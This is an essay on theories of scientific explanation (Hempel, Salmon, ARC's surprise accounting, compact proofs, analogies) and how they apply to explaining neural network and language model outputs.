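The most famous counterexample to Hempel's model is a flagpole. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s$ that depends on the sun's angle above the horizon, $\theta$:

$$s=\frac{h}{\tan\theta}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad h=s\,\tan\theta$$

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height explains the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second argument meets all of Hempel's conditions, but no one would say that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

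Salmon's counterexample is a man who regularly takes birth-control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not. The premises are true and the outcome is certain, but the pills have nothing to do with it. An irrelevant premise can ruin an explanation even though it leaves the argument valid.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel considered these cases a purely practical matter. In his view, the arguments are explanations, but useless ones. This position is consistent, but few philosophers have accepted it, and it leaves out what matters for black-box models. The loan applicant wants to know what her refusal depended on, and she cannot use a theory that fails to distinguish the pole from the shadow, or the pills from the man's sex, to check whether she has found out.

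Other cases show that an explanation doesn't need to give us reason to expect the outcome. Someone who smokes two packs of cigarettes a day for 40 years probably won't get lung cancer, but if he does, his smoking will usually be a large part of the explanation. A defender of Hempel can reply that the cancer would have been predictable if we had known all the facts about the smoker. That may be right, but it assumes that every event has causes that determine it, which physics gives us reason to doubt. People also accept the explanation long before they have all the facts.

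In the model Salmon proposed in 1971, an explanation is a collection of the factors that change the probability of the outcome, together with the correct probabilities. He concluded that an explanation is not an argument. If only 20% of patients recover quickly after a certain treatment, the treatment and the 20% can still explain why one of them did. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same facts would also have explained why the patient did not recover quickly, had that happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the alternative view that a statistical theory explains the probability and not the individual outcome.

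### An improbable answer from a language model

This choice matters in practice for language models. To give a one-word answer, a language model calculates a probability for each possible word, and a program then picks one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model whether a contract allows her to sublet her flat. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 and "no" 0.03. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and prints "yes" if the number is below 0.97. It draws 0.981, so the answer is "no".

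On Hempel's account of statistical explanation, the probabilities would have explained a "yes" but cannot explain the "no". On Salmon's, they explain either answer equally well. I think it is more useful to ask separately why the model strongly favoured "yes" and why the printed word was "no". The first has to do with the contract and the model's weights, and the second is mostly due to an unlucky draw.

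We could make the "no" inevitable by adding the random draw to the premises. Computers usually produce random numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number called a seed, so the seed, the formula and the probabilities together entail "no". But the seed has nothing to do with subletting, and with other seeds the answer would be "yes" about 97 times in 100.

The user, who sees only the "no", may go back to the contract, find a clause about the landlord's consent, and feel that the answer had to be "no". At most, the clause explains why "no" had a 3% chance rather than a smaller one. If she asks the same question 100 times, there is about a 95% chance that at least one answer will be "no" ($1-0.97^{100}\approx 0.95$). So a person who searches a hundred answers for a strange one will nearly always find one, and has little reason to expect a special cause behind it.

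### Calculating the output of a network

Anyone with a full copy of a network can prove that an output was inevitable, because the weights, input and random seed determine it, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But the same proof works when the network is wrong, and when its weights are still random and it has learned nothing, so it doesn't help anyone understand the output.

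The counterexamples to Hempel's account also apply to explanations of models. Suppose a bank's model doubles an applicant's points for income and adds her points for savings. With 3 points for income and 4 for savings, she gets a total of 10. We can deduce her 4 points for savings from the total and the income points, but the total does not explain her savings any more than the shadow explains the pole. Like the man's pills, many of the numbers in a network may have no effect on the outcome. In the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote out, for example, nearly all the weights were zero. A derivation that includes every multiplication by zero is as valid as one that leaves them all out.

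Salmon made a more general point using Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, and can therefore predict everything. He argued that the demon would still lack scientific understanding, because it would not know which things cause which. A person with a network's weights and a fast computer is rather like this demon with respect to that network. She can get the right output for any input, but she may have no idea what the output depends on. She does have an advantage over the demon as Salmon describes it, because she can change the inputs and see how the output changes, which she could not learn by rerunning the original calculation.

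Erasmus and colleagues nevertheless count the calculation as an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain why it put an image in a certain category, they would list the weights, the connections and the image's pixel values, and add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. (Read literally, their premises also include the output value, which would make the deduction circular, but the deduction works without it.) They acknowledge that this view admits many bad explanations. They think the job of interpretation is to turn an explanation into another that people can understand more easily.

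Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their claim is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has an explanation in that sense. If it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output, Páez thinks it is false. He has three main reasons:

- Even if we could see all the weights, we would not know what they mean in terms of the original input, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others.
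- Many different settings of the weights would have fitted the training data equally well, so nobody can verify which of them produced the output.
- A list of weights is not a law. Hempel insisted that a law must be general and can't just summarize a finite number of particular facts, and Páez thinks a trained network is exactly such a collection of facts.

The first reason is correct, but it is about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues already agree that complexity reduces understanding. The second seems to me mistaken about any model whose weights are available. The training data do not determine the weights, but the developer can read the weights from the file instead of inferring them from the data. Páez's objection does apply to someone who can use a company's model only over the internet, because she cannot read its weights.

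The objection about laws is stronger. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that "any machine that performs this calculation with these weights will give this output for this input" is a general statement. But it is a truth of arithmetic, and it would be strange if Hempel's requirement for a law of nature were so easy to meet. So the mammogram calculation is a deduction, but probably not a deductive-nomological explanation by Hempel's own standards.

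I don't think it matters much who is right about the word. Both sides agree that a patient or doctor who was given the whole calculation would not understand the result. Páez proposes to talk about "understandable AI" and to judge understanding by how successfully people use the system. Erasmus and colleagues keep the word "explanation" but rely on interpretation to make explanations understandable. On either view, proving that the output was inevitable is easier than helping someone understand it.

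### What survives of the view

Showing that an output was to be expected can still help explain it, even if it was not certain, as long as the premises are relevant. For example, the husky classifier tends to answer "wolf" when the lower part of a picture is pale, and this husky was standing in snow, so "wolf" was to be expected. This has the form of Hempel's statistical explanation, with a rough generalization about one classifier in place of a law. The full calculation would prove that the output was inevitable, but this explanation is much better because it picks out what the output depended on and leaves out nearly everything else.

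The explanation based on pale backgrounds also could not have explained the opposite answer. Someone who had known about the backgrounds beforehand would have expected "wolf" for this photograph and been surprised by "husky". The stories in the hindsight experiments did not rule out the opposite outcome. A student could fit the same facts about the Gurkhas to a victory or a defeat, so knowing them beforehand would not have told her which to expect.

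When chance plays a part in an outcome, a good explanation can leave that outcome unexpected. The user who asked about subletting should still find the "no" surprising after she learns how the model produced it. Surprise accounting, which scores explanations in bits, includes this remaining surprise in the score. An explanation that makes the "no" seem inevitable without mentioning the random draw is wrong.

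## Measuring how much surprise an explanation removes

Hempel thought an explanation should show that the outcome was to be expected. Fischhoff's students judged intuitively how predictable an outcome was, and did it badly, but anyone who can assign probabilities to outcomes can calculate it.

Surprise is usually measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Heads on a fair coin has 1 bit of surprise, an event with one chance in eight has 3, and a certain event has none. The surprises of independent events add up, so ten heads in a row have 10 bits.

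### Weight of evidence for a single output

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, explain single outputs with a measure called the weight of evidence, which they trace back to Peirce. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that the model gives a certain output, and let $e$ be a fact about the input. The weight of $e$ in favour of $h$ is

$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\log_2\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not-}h)}$$

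By Bayes' rule, this is also the amount that $e$ adds to the log odds of $h$:

$$\log_2\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\text{not-}h\mid e)}=\log_2\frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not-}h)}+\text{woe}(h:e)$$

Suppose the bank's model refuses one applicant in five, so the odds of a refusal are 1:4. Of the applicants it refuses, 40% have missed a payment in the past year, compared with 5% of those it approves. A missed payment is therefore eight times as likely among refused applicants as among approved ones, and its weight is $\log_2 8=3$ bits. It raises the odds of a refusal from 1:4 to 2:1, which in bits is a rise in the log odds from $-2$ to $-2+3=1$. Counting people gives the same odds, since out of 1,000 applicants, 80 of the 200 refused and 40 of the 800 approved have missed a payment.

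These 3 bits include more than the surprise that the explanation removes. Mentioning the missed payment raised the probability of a refusal from 20% to 67%, so the refusal's surprise fell by 1.74 bits, from 2.32 to 0.58. The other 1.26 bits are the increase in how surprising an approval would have been. The stories in the hindsight experiments lacked this second part. If a short employment record is equally common among approved and refused applicants, its weight is zero, even if it seems to lead naturally to a refusal.

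The weights of several facts add up if each is calculated given the facts before it. Suppose a credit agency automatically flags everyone who misses a payment, and nobody else. The missed payment and the flag each weigh 3 bits alone, but only 3 together, because anyone who knows about the payment already knows about the flag. When the full calculation is too difficult, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow a shortcut that treats the facts as independent given the output. In this example, the shortcut would give 6 bits instead of 3, and odds of 16 to 1.

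The order also matters, because whichever of the two facts comes first gets all 3 bits. If the model uses only payments, an explanation that lists the flag first will still give the flag all the credit. Like the flagpole's shadow, the flag gives a good reason to expect the refusal, but the refusal does not depend on it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing an order from known independence relations, at random, or by weight, but none of these methods would reliably put the payment first.

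The method can be applied to a black box by fitting a separate statistical model to its predictions and using that model to estimate how common each feature is for each output. In a study of ten machine-learning practitioners using a tool based on the method, seven struggled with prior probabilities in a tutorial of about 40 minutes, although they did better with the tool itself. This difficulty is worrying because 3 bits mean little without the prior. If the prior odds of a refusal were 1 to 1,000, the same missed payment would raise them only to 1 to 125.

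### Surprise accounting for a pattern of outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a way to score explanations of patterns, such as a model's being right nearly every time. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the basic formula:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

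A good explanation keeps the sum of two terms small. The first is roughly the number of coincidences in the explanation, and the second is how unlikely the pattern in the outputs still is, given the explanation. Without the first term, anyone could get a perfect score by listing every output.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into two halves of seven gates each, and a final gate combines the results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit always outputs TRUE.

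| What the explanation mentions | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Someone with no explanation would treat each output as the toss of a fair coin, so each output would carry one bit of surprise. Eight binary inputs have $2^8=256$ possible settings, so the outputs for all of them would carry 256 bits.

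The first clue is that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of only $\log_2(1/0.75)\approx0.415$ bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit.

The second clue comes from comparing the two halves position by position. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other has none, and in later layers the two halves match. These 15 comparisons add 15 bits to the explanation and show that the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 in the first layer and halves with each layer of gates, because nobody has yet noticed any pattern in the ANDs and ORs. By the final gate it is −0.125. An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, and the probability of this falls from 25% to about 21.9%. The explanation is 15 bits longer and removes another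 15.08 bits of surprise, so the total hardly changes.

The last clue is that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. The final gate therefore computes "X or not X", which is always TRUE. The pattern is now completely unsurprising, and all the remaining bits are in the explanation.

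ARC can rule out an explanation with a total surprise of only 15 bits, barring a fluke, because it knows how the circuit was built. The builder chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. The 23 bits account for what this procedure fixed, so there should be no further pattern to find. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the pattern, also measured in bits. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

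By the same rule, if a network has memorised facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation of its answers unless some account of how the network generalises has a lower total.

### Why proofs get weaker as they get shorter

The 23-bit explanation of the circuit is also a proof that the circuit always outputs TRUE. For a neural network, a proof might show that the accuracy is at least a certain level. One can always prove this by running the network on every possible input, but that proof is very long and provides no insight. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

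Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the proofs in between. They trained 151 tiny transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. By inspecting the weights, they found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers, copy whatever they attend to, and are hardly affected by a number's position in the list. They used these facts to shorten the proofs.

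| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | at least 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | $2^{25}$ | at least 95.31% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ | at least 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is only 4.6 points lower. The third takes a sixteenth of the work of the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower.

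A prover can skip cases only if she knows why they will turn out like the ones she checked. For any part of the network she can't explain, she has to assume the values that would damage its performance most, so the guarantee tests her understanding. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that their simplified account fitted better. In the class of proofs where this was clearest, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

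Small errors in a simplified account of a network can accumulate. Suppose the account leaves out 10,000 effects, each of which changes a total by +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the effects will mostly cancel and the total will typically be off by about 100. But someone who can't prove that they cancel has to allow for an error of 10,000. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in a network with one layer. When they simplified several of its matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A large network has far more parts that can interact, and there may be no short explanation of why their errors don't build up.

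ARC helped fund this work but thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It is hard to prove a lack of structure, and mathematicians have not managed it even for the digits of π. They expect a tenth of the digits to be 0 because nobody has found a reason for any digit to be more common than another. ARC wants to explain networks in the same way, using what it calls heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation is a best guess that takes into account any structure someone has pointed out and assumes there is no more. Unlike a proof, it may turn out to be wrong when someone finds further structure.

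Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to the network that outputs the largest number. Wu estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and according to ARC, the results came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs had.

### Explaining networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, on which researchers can try out such explanations. For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. Running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers also gives an estimate, but not an explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise of the estimate is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

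The networks that ARC has studied longest have to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update a set of hidden units after each. The simplest of the three that ARC describes has two hidden units and 10 parameters. It reads only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it has to give the position of the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

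The network produces a score for each position and picks the higher one. ARC shows that the difference between the scores is always $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive but change between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. The explanation then costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude.
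- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions. This is enough to ensure the right answer there.
- 22 bits for the fact that in the other two regions, where the two numbers can be almost equal, $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to about one part in $2^{11}$.

The slight mismatch in the last two regions also explains the errors. It leaves a thin wedge of inputs for which the network outputs the wrong number. The wedge covers about one part in $2\pi\times2^{11}$ of the plane, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured error rate, so almost no surprise remains.

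ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that produced this network, but it did not measure that amount. It knows only that the amount cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 at 32 bits per weight. ARC has better evidence that it understands the network, because its analysis also enabled it to write a version by hand that is always right. That version's weights are all 1 or −1, and its two scores are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

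The second network has 32 parameters, takes in three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. It has too many regions for ARC to be satisfied with checking each one, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the first. ARC again built a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

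The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, takes in ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can describe five of its units quite precisely. Unit 2 approximately holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if they were all negative). Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum, and unit 7 holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Units 6 and 1 do much the same as unit 7, but each leaves out one recent number when finding the largest. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

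ARC still does not claim to understand the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have too many strong connections for the same kind of analysis, and ARC could not match most of the trained units with units in its own version. It also ignored the errors in its approximations, which grow as the units become more complicated. A reader could not calculate from ARC's description why the accuracy is 95.3% and not 80%, even though she might well feel that she understood how the network worked.

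### Attempts since AlgZoo

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights as efficiently as random sampling does. Sampling is hard to match because running the network on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Readers who took up the challenge soon described more of the network's behaviour, but largely by fitting formulas to the activity they observed. Nobody seems to have produced the estimate ARC asked for.

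Research has progressed further on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that works out how the weights transform the distribution of inputs. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, although software overhead still takes up most of its running time. The paper conjectures that such methods, if given a network's training history, can match any other way of estimating what the network will do.

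ARC has also started a public competition to estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights. In its first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* is an account of that phase by an entrant who placed 133rd of 311. Sampling methods did best. One team calculated that the standard formulas would have placed only about fifth even with every approximation replaced by the exact value. This may be due as much to the networks' shape as to the formulas, since jamesrahenry found the two approaches almost equally good for networks of this shape, and formulas do better in wider, shallower ones.

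Two teams also found that multiplying the answer by roughly 0.992 made the formulas about three times better, but nobody knows why. By ARC's accounting, this number improves a prediction but adds to the explanation's surprise, because it just happens to work.

### Objections

Surprise accounting does not work well for single outputs. Suppose someone runs ARC's circuit once and asks why the answer was TRUE. With no explanation, the surprise is 1 bit. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit and leaves 0.415 bits of surprise, for a total of 1.415, so giving no explanation scores best. The full explanation takes 23 bits, so it improves on no explanation only when there are at least 24 outputs to explain. This makes sense if the aim is to summarize a pattern, but a loan applicant who has been refused once still wants to know what that refusal depended on.

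The score handles chance sensibly. If we know the language model had a 0.03 probability of answering "no" about subletting, its answer still carries 5.06 bits of surprise. Adding that the random draw fell in that 3% removes the surprise but lengthens the explanation by 5.06 bits, so the total stays the same, and making the "no" look inevitable doesn't improve the score.

Explaining a pattern does not automatically explain each case. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats it as a separate problem to check whether a particular output happened "because of" a given explanation. Its example is a model that often predicts that a human face will appear on a camera. The model may expect a person to stand in front of the camera, or expect somebody to tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. An explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish these two cases,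 and ARC does not yet have a general way to find one.

Another problem is that the score depends on what one assumes to be random. ARC counts 1 bit for noticing the final OR because it treats AND and OR as equally likely. If circuits of this kind ended with an OR nine times out of ten, noticing it would count for only 0.15 bits. Someone who expected most such circuits to give a constant output would find very little to explain. Weight of evidence has a similar weakness, because the odds of a refusal depend on whether one compares the applicant with all applicants or only with those with similar incomes.

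It is also not always clear which parts of an explanation to count. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts checking the weights but not the reasoning that follows, since the reasoning would be the same for other weights. This seems fair, but Wu found it confusing to separate an argument about a network from the procedure that turns the argument into an estimate, and treated them as a single object. If the procedure can contain facts about the network, a person can improve the score by moving facts there. ARC responds that its conclusions are always open to revision, and it hopes to make them robust by searching thoroughly for structure. This is a reasonable research plan, but for now people have to agree informally on what to count.

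Critics of the programme have raised a deeper problem with networks that learn from real data. Such a network learns some facts about the world without the reasons for them being in its weights. Suppose a network has separately memorised a table of tides and a table of the phases of the moon. A search for the explanation with the lowest total surprise might connect the two tables through gravity, although the network never does. The resulting explanation would be false of the network, even though it explained the tides better. ARC expects to search for explanations during training, to account for how training shaped the network, but nobody has shown that this would solve the problem. The networks in AlgZoo avoid it because their tasks are purely mathematical.

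Finally, an explanation with a low score may be unintelligible. The 23-bit explanation of the circuit is easy to follow, but ARC does not expect explanations of large networks to be. For example, the outputs of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, show a simple pattern: "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together. ARC's "very simple hope" is that an explanation of this pattern would need no more than 175 billion parameters. Even that is too optimistic in general, because a few simple rules can produce patterns that take much longer to explain than the rules take to state.

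ARC accepts this consequence. It wants a computer to find the explanations and use them to check whether a network is safe, and it considers explanations that people can understand a much harder goal. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" as "interpretability". If the approach works, a bank may be able to learn how often its model will make a certain kind of mistake. But a loan applicant who asked for the explanation could receive a file as large as the model and no easier to read than its weights.

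## Explaining the unfamiliar by familiar analogies

People often explain language models by comparing them to familiar things, such as a phone's autocomplete, a parrot or an eager intern. One view of explanation supports this practice. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that we explain a situation by reducing it to elements so familiar that we take them for granted and stop being curious.

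Norman Campbell, also a physicist, had given analogies an even larger role in *Physics: The Elements* (1920). He thought a theory needs hypotheses about things nobody can observe, a "dictionary" that connects them with measurements, and an analogy with something whose laws people already know. A standard example is the theory that a gas consists of tiny elastic balls. We know how balls bounce, so we can see that squeezing a gas into half the space doubles its pressure because the balls hit each patch of wall twice as often. Campbell pointed out that anyone can invent hypotheses and a dictionary from which a known law follows, but he thought the result would be worthless as a theory without an analogy.

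### Familiar but not understood

The philosopher Michael Friedman objected in 1974 that science often explains familiar things by unfamiliar ones. For example, it explains why a straw looks bent in a glass of water by electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar than straws. People can also be familiar with something without understanding it, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants were with zippers. Friedman thought an explanation should instead reduce the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this approach as "unificationist".

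Physicists are familiar with electromagnetic waves, as a defender of Bridgman might reply, but they became familiar with them by learning to use the theory, and this ability seems to be what matters. Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to a scientist if she can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. With the gas, she can reason that heating makes the balls move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Familiarity can help, but it is neither necessary nor enough. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought it absurd that the sun could pull on the earth across empty space, yet physicists learned to reason with the idea very well.

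According to de Regt, a good analogy is useful because people can reason with it. Their conclusions may still be wrong, because a gas or a network may not behave like the thing they compared it to.

### What should carry over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) describes how an analogy can produce understanding. The reader has to match the parts of a familiar base with the parts of an unfamiliar target. Relations between the parts should carry over, but the parts' surface features should not. When someone compares an atom to the solar system, the reader should infer that the nucleus attracts the electrons as the sun attracts the planets, but not that the nucleus is yellow and hot. Gentner also thought that people prefer connected relations, such as the sun attracting the planets and the planets circling it, where the first explains the second.

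We can test an analogy by listing the relations that should carry over, working out what they predict about the target, checking those predictions, and marking where they fail. The comparison of an atom to the solar system fails fairly early, because electrons do not follow definite paths as planets do. Gray and Holyoak (2021) argue that an imperfect analogy can still be valuable in a classroom if the instructor recognises its shortcomings.

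Consider the claim that a language model is just autocomplete. A phone's keyboard takes the text so far and suggests likely next words. Applied to a language model, this makes several predictions:

- The model produces its answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far. This is correct. It also helps explain why the answer about subletting could change from one try to the next.
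- It learned which words to produce by predicting text that people wrote. This is right about the first stage of training, but developers then train the model further to act as an assistant.
- At each step, it works only on the next word. This is false of at least one model.

The evidence against the last prediction comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with a method that lists the words a layer's activity tends to make the model say, immediately or later. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the top word was "orange" in a range of layers, and changed to the rest of "crookedly" only in the final layers. When they told it to work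 out $3^2-2$ while copying the same sentence, the list went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". Neither the fruit nor the arithmetic appeared in the copied text.

Comparing a language model to a phone's autocomplete helps explain why its answers vary, but it is a bad way to predict what the model can't do. People who make the comparison often mean that the model must be stupid. A phone's suggestions are often silly, but this is a surface feature of phones. Producing one word at a time does not limit how much a program can calculate before each word. Anyone who uses the analogy should probably say which of the model's behaviours it explains and which it doesn't.

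### Experiments with analogies

Most readers don't examine an analogy this carefully. Wiley and Jaeger (2015), in *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension*, studied sixth-grade pupils learning about the causes of climate change. Their findings suggest that graphs and analogies can make pupils worse at judging how well they understand.

Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018), in *When Analogies Harm*, studied how analogies affect university students' ability to judge which texts they have understood. In their first experiment, 83 students read texts of about 550 words on five scientific topics. Half of the students read versions with analogies, which compared, for example, the eye to a camera and the circulation of blood to a city's plumbing. After each text, all the students predicted how many of five test questions they would get right, and after the last text they took the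 tests. The team then calculated the correlation between each student's predictions and scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the scores, and 0 that the predictions did not indicate which texts the student had understood best. In earlier studies without analogies or special instructions, the correlation was typically about 0.27.

The students also described how they had made their predictions. Nearly two-thirds had used superficial cues, such as how interesting the text was or how much of it they remembered. The others had used cues more closely tied to their understanding, such as whether they could explain the main ideas to themselves. A second experiment with 98 students used six topics and better analogies.

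| Experiment and cues used | Correlation without analogies | Correlation with analogies |
|---|---|---|
| First, superficial | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| First, closer to understanding | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Second, superficial | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Second, closer to understanding | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The negative correlations are small and may be zero, but even zero means that these students could not tell which topics they had understood best. In the second experiment, the analogies helped people learn, raising the average score from about 2.2 to 2.6 out of 5. So an analogy can improve someone's understanding and still make her worse at judging which topics she understands. Wiley and colleagues suggest that some readers judged how well they understood the analogy instead of the topic. For example, a student who knows how a parked car traps heat may feel that she also knows how the atmosphere traps it.

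The students in these two experiments chose their own cues, so those who used better ones may have differed in other ways. In a third experiment, Wiley and colleagues gave 100 students texts with analogies and randomly told half the students to consider whether they could explain the process to a friend. The correlation was 0.34 for these students and 0.06 for those told to consider things like interest and ease of reading. Two other measures of accuracy showed no clear difference. The instruction probably helps, but it may help just as much with texts without analogies, which no group read.

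The analogies in these experiments came with explanations of how the two things correspond, which textbooks usually leave out. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, cite a survey of 874 analogies in introductory geoscience materials, 81% of which had no such explanation. A typical one compares magma rising through denser rock to oil rising above vinegar in salad dressing.

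Griffin and colleagues showed 61 students 37 short statements about geology and asked how likely they were to understand a text about each. Students who saw the statements with analogies gave an average rating of 3.45 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.96 for those who saw them without. The average for every statement was at least as high with the analogy as without it, although the analogies made the statements longer and harder to read. But when 54 other students read the same sentences in texts of about 1,000 words, the analogies raised neither their predicted test scores nor their actual ones. Whether or not they had read analogies, the students expected to get about 1.2 more questions right out of five than they did.

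A brief analogy seems to make people more confident when they have little else to go on, and reading a long text about glaciers seems able to correct this. The evidence is inconsistent, though. *Reading analogies can lead to illusions of understanding in Geoscience*, a poster by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, reports that simple analogies inflated judgments of texts of this length without improving understanding. Explanations of AI outputs are usually closer in length to single statements than to these texts, so the added confidence from brief analogies is the more worrying result for them.

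He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, tested analogies as explanations of AI outputs. Suppose a model diagnoses prostate cancer from a tissue sample, and its explanation includes the phrase "cribriform and fused glands". Most patients won't know what these are. The team's example of an analogy is that such glands are definitely a sign of prostate cancer, just as a horn is definitely a sign of a unicorn.

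The team had 100 online workers write 600 analogies of this kind and asked experts to rate them. Then 280 people without medical training did a skin cancer task with help from an AI system that sometimes made mistakes, in five conditions with different kinds of explanation. The full analogies did not improve people's understanding of the system, or make them significantly better at relying on it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Offering analogies on request may even have made them worse at this. People did relatively better with only the medical half of the explanation, although it also led some to rely on the system too much.

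This study is from before 2025, but its result does not depend much on how advanced the AI was, because the analogies were about medicine. He and colleagues still see promise in high-quality analogies adapted to the person, based on participants' written comments about the analogies. The unicorn analogy is flawed because a horse-like animal with a horn is a unicorn by definition, whereas a pathologist can misread a gland. The comparison makes the diagnosis sound more certain without giving the patient any way to tell when the model might be wrong. It also describes how glands relate to cancer, but the model may have relied on something else in the image.

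### Names for the parts of a network

Interpretability researchers use analogies too, often in a single word. They may call a unit a "dog detector", or say that a model "plans" the end of a rhyme or "knows" that a sentence is in the past tense. A network's parts come without names, so researchers need to give them some. But mistaking a name for an explanation is a well-known fallacy, as in the claim that a network answered "wolf" because its wolf unit fired. Likewise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about it, such as how it develops.

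We can test these names the same way we test longer analogies. A smoke detector responds to smoke, stays quiet without it, and sets off an alarm that people act on. If a unit is a dog detector, it should respond to unusual breeds as well as golden retrievers, and not to cats or to the lawns that dogs often stand on. The rest of the network should also use its activity as a sign of a dog. If a model plans a rhyme, something in it should represent the rhyming word before it writes the rest of the line, and changing that representation should change the words leading up to the rhyme.

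A common way to name a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset seemed to share a simple theme, but those in another dataset suggested a different one. The team called this an interpretability illusion and also found it in combinations of neurons.

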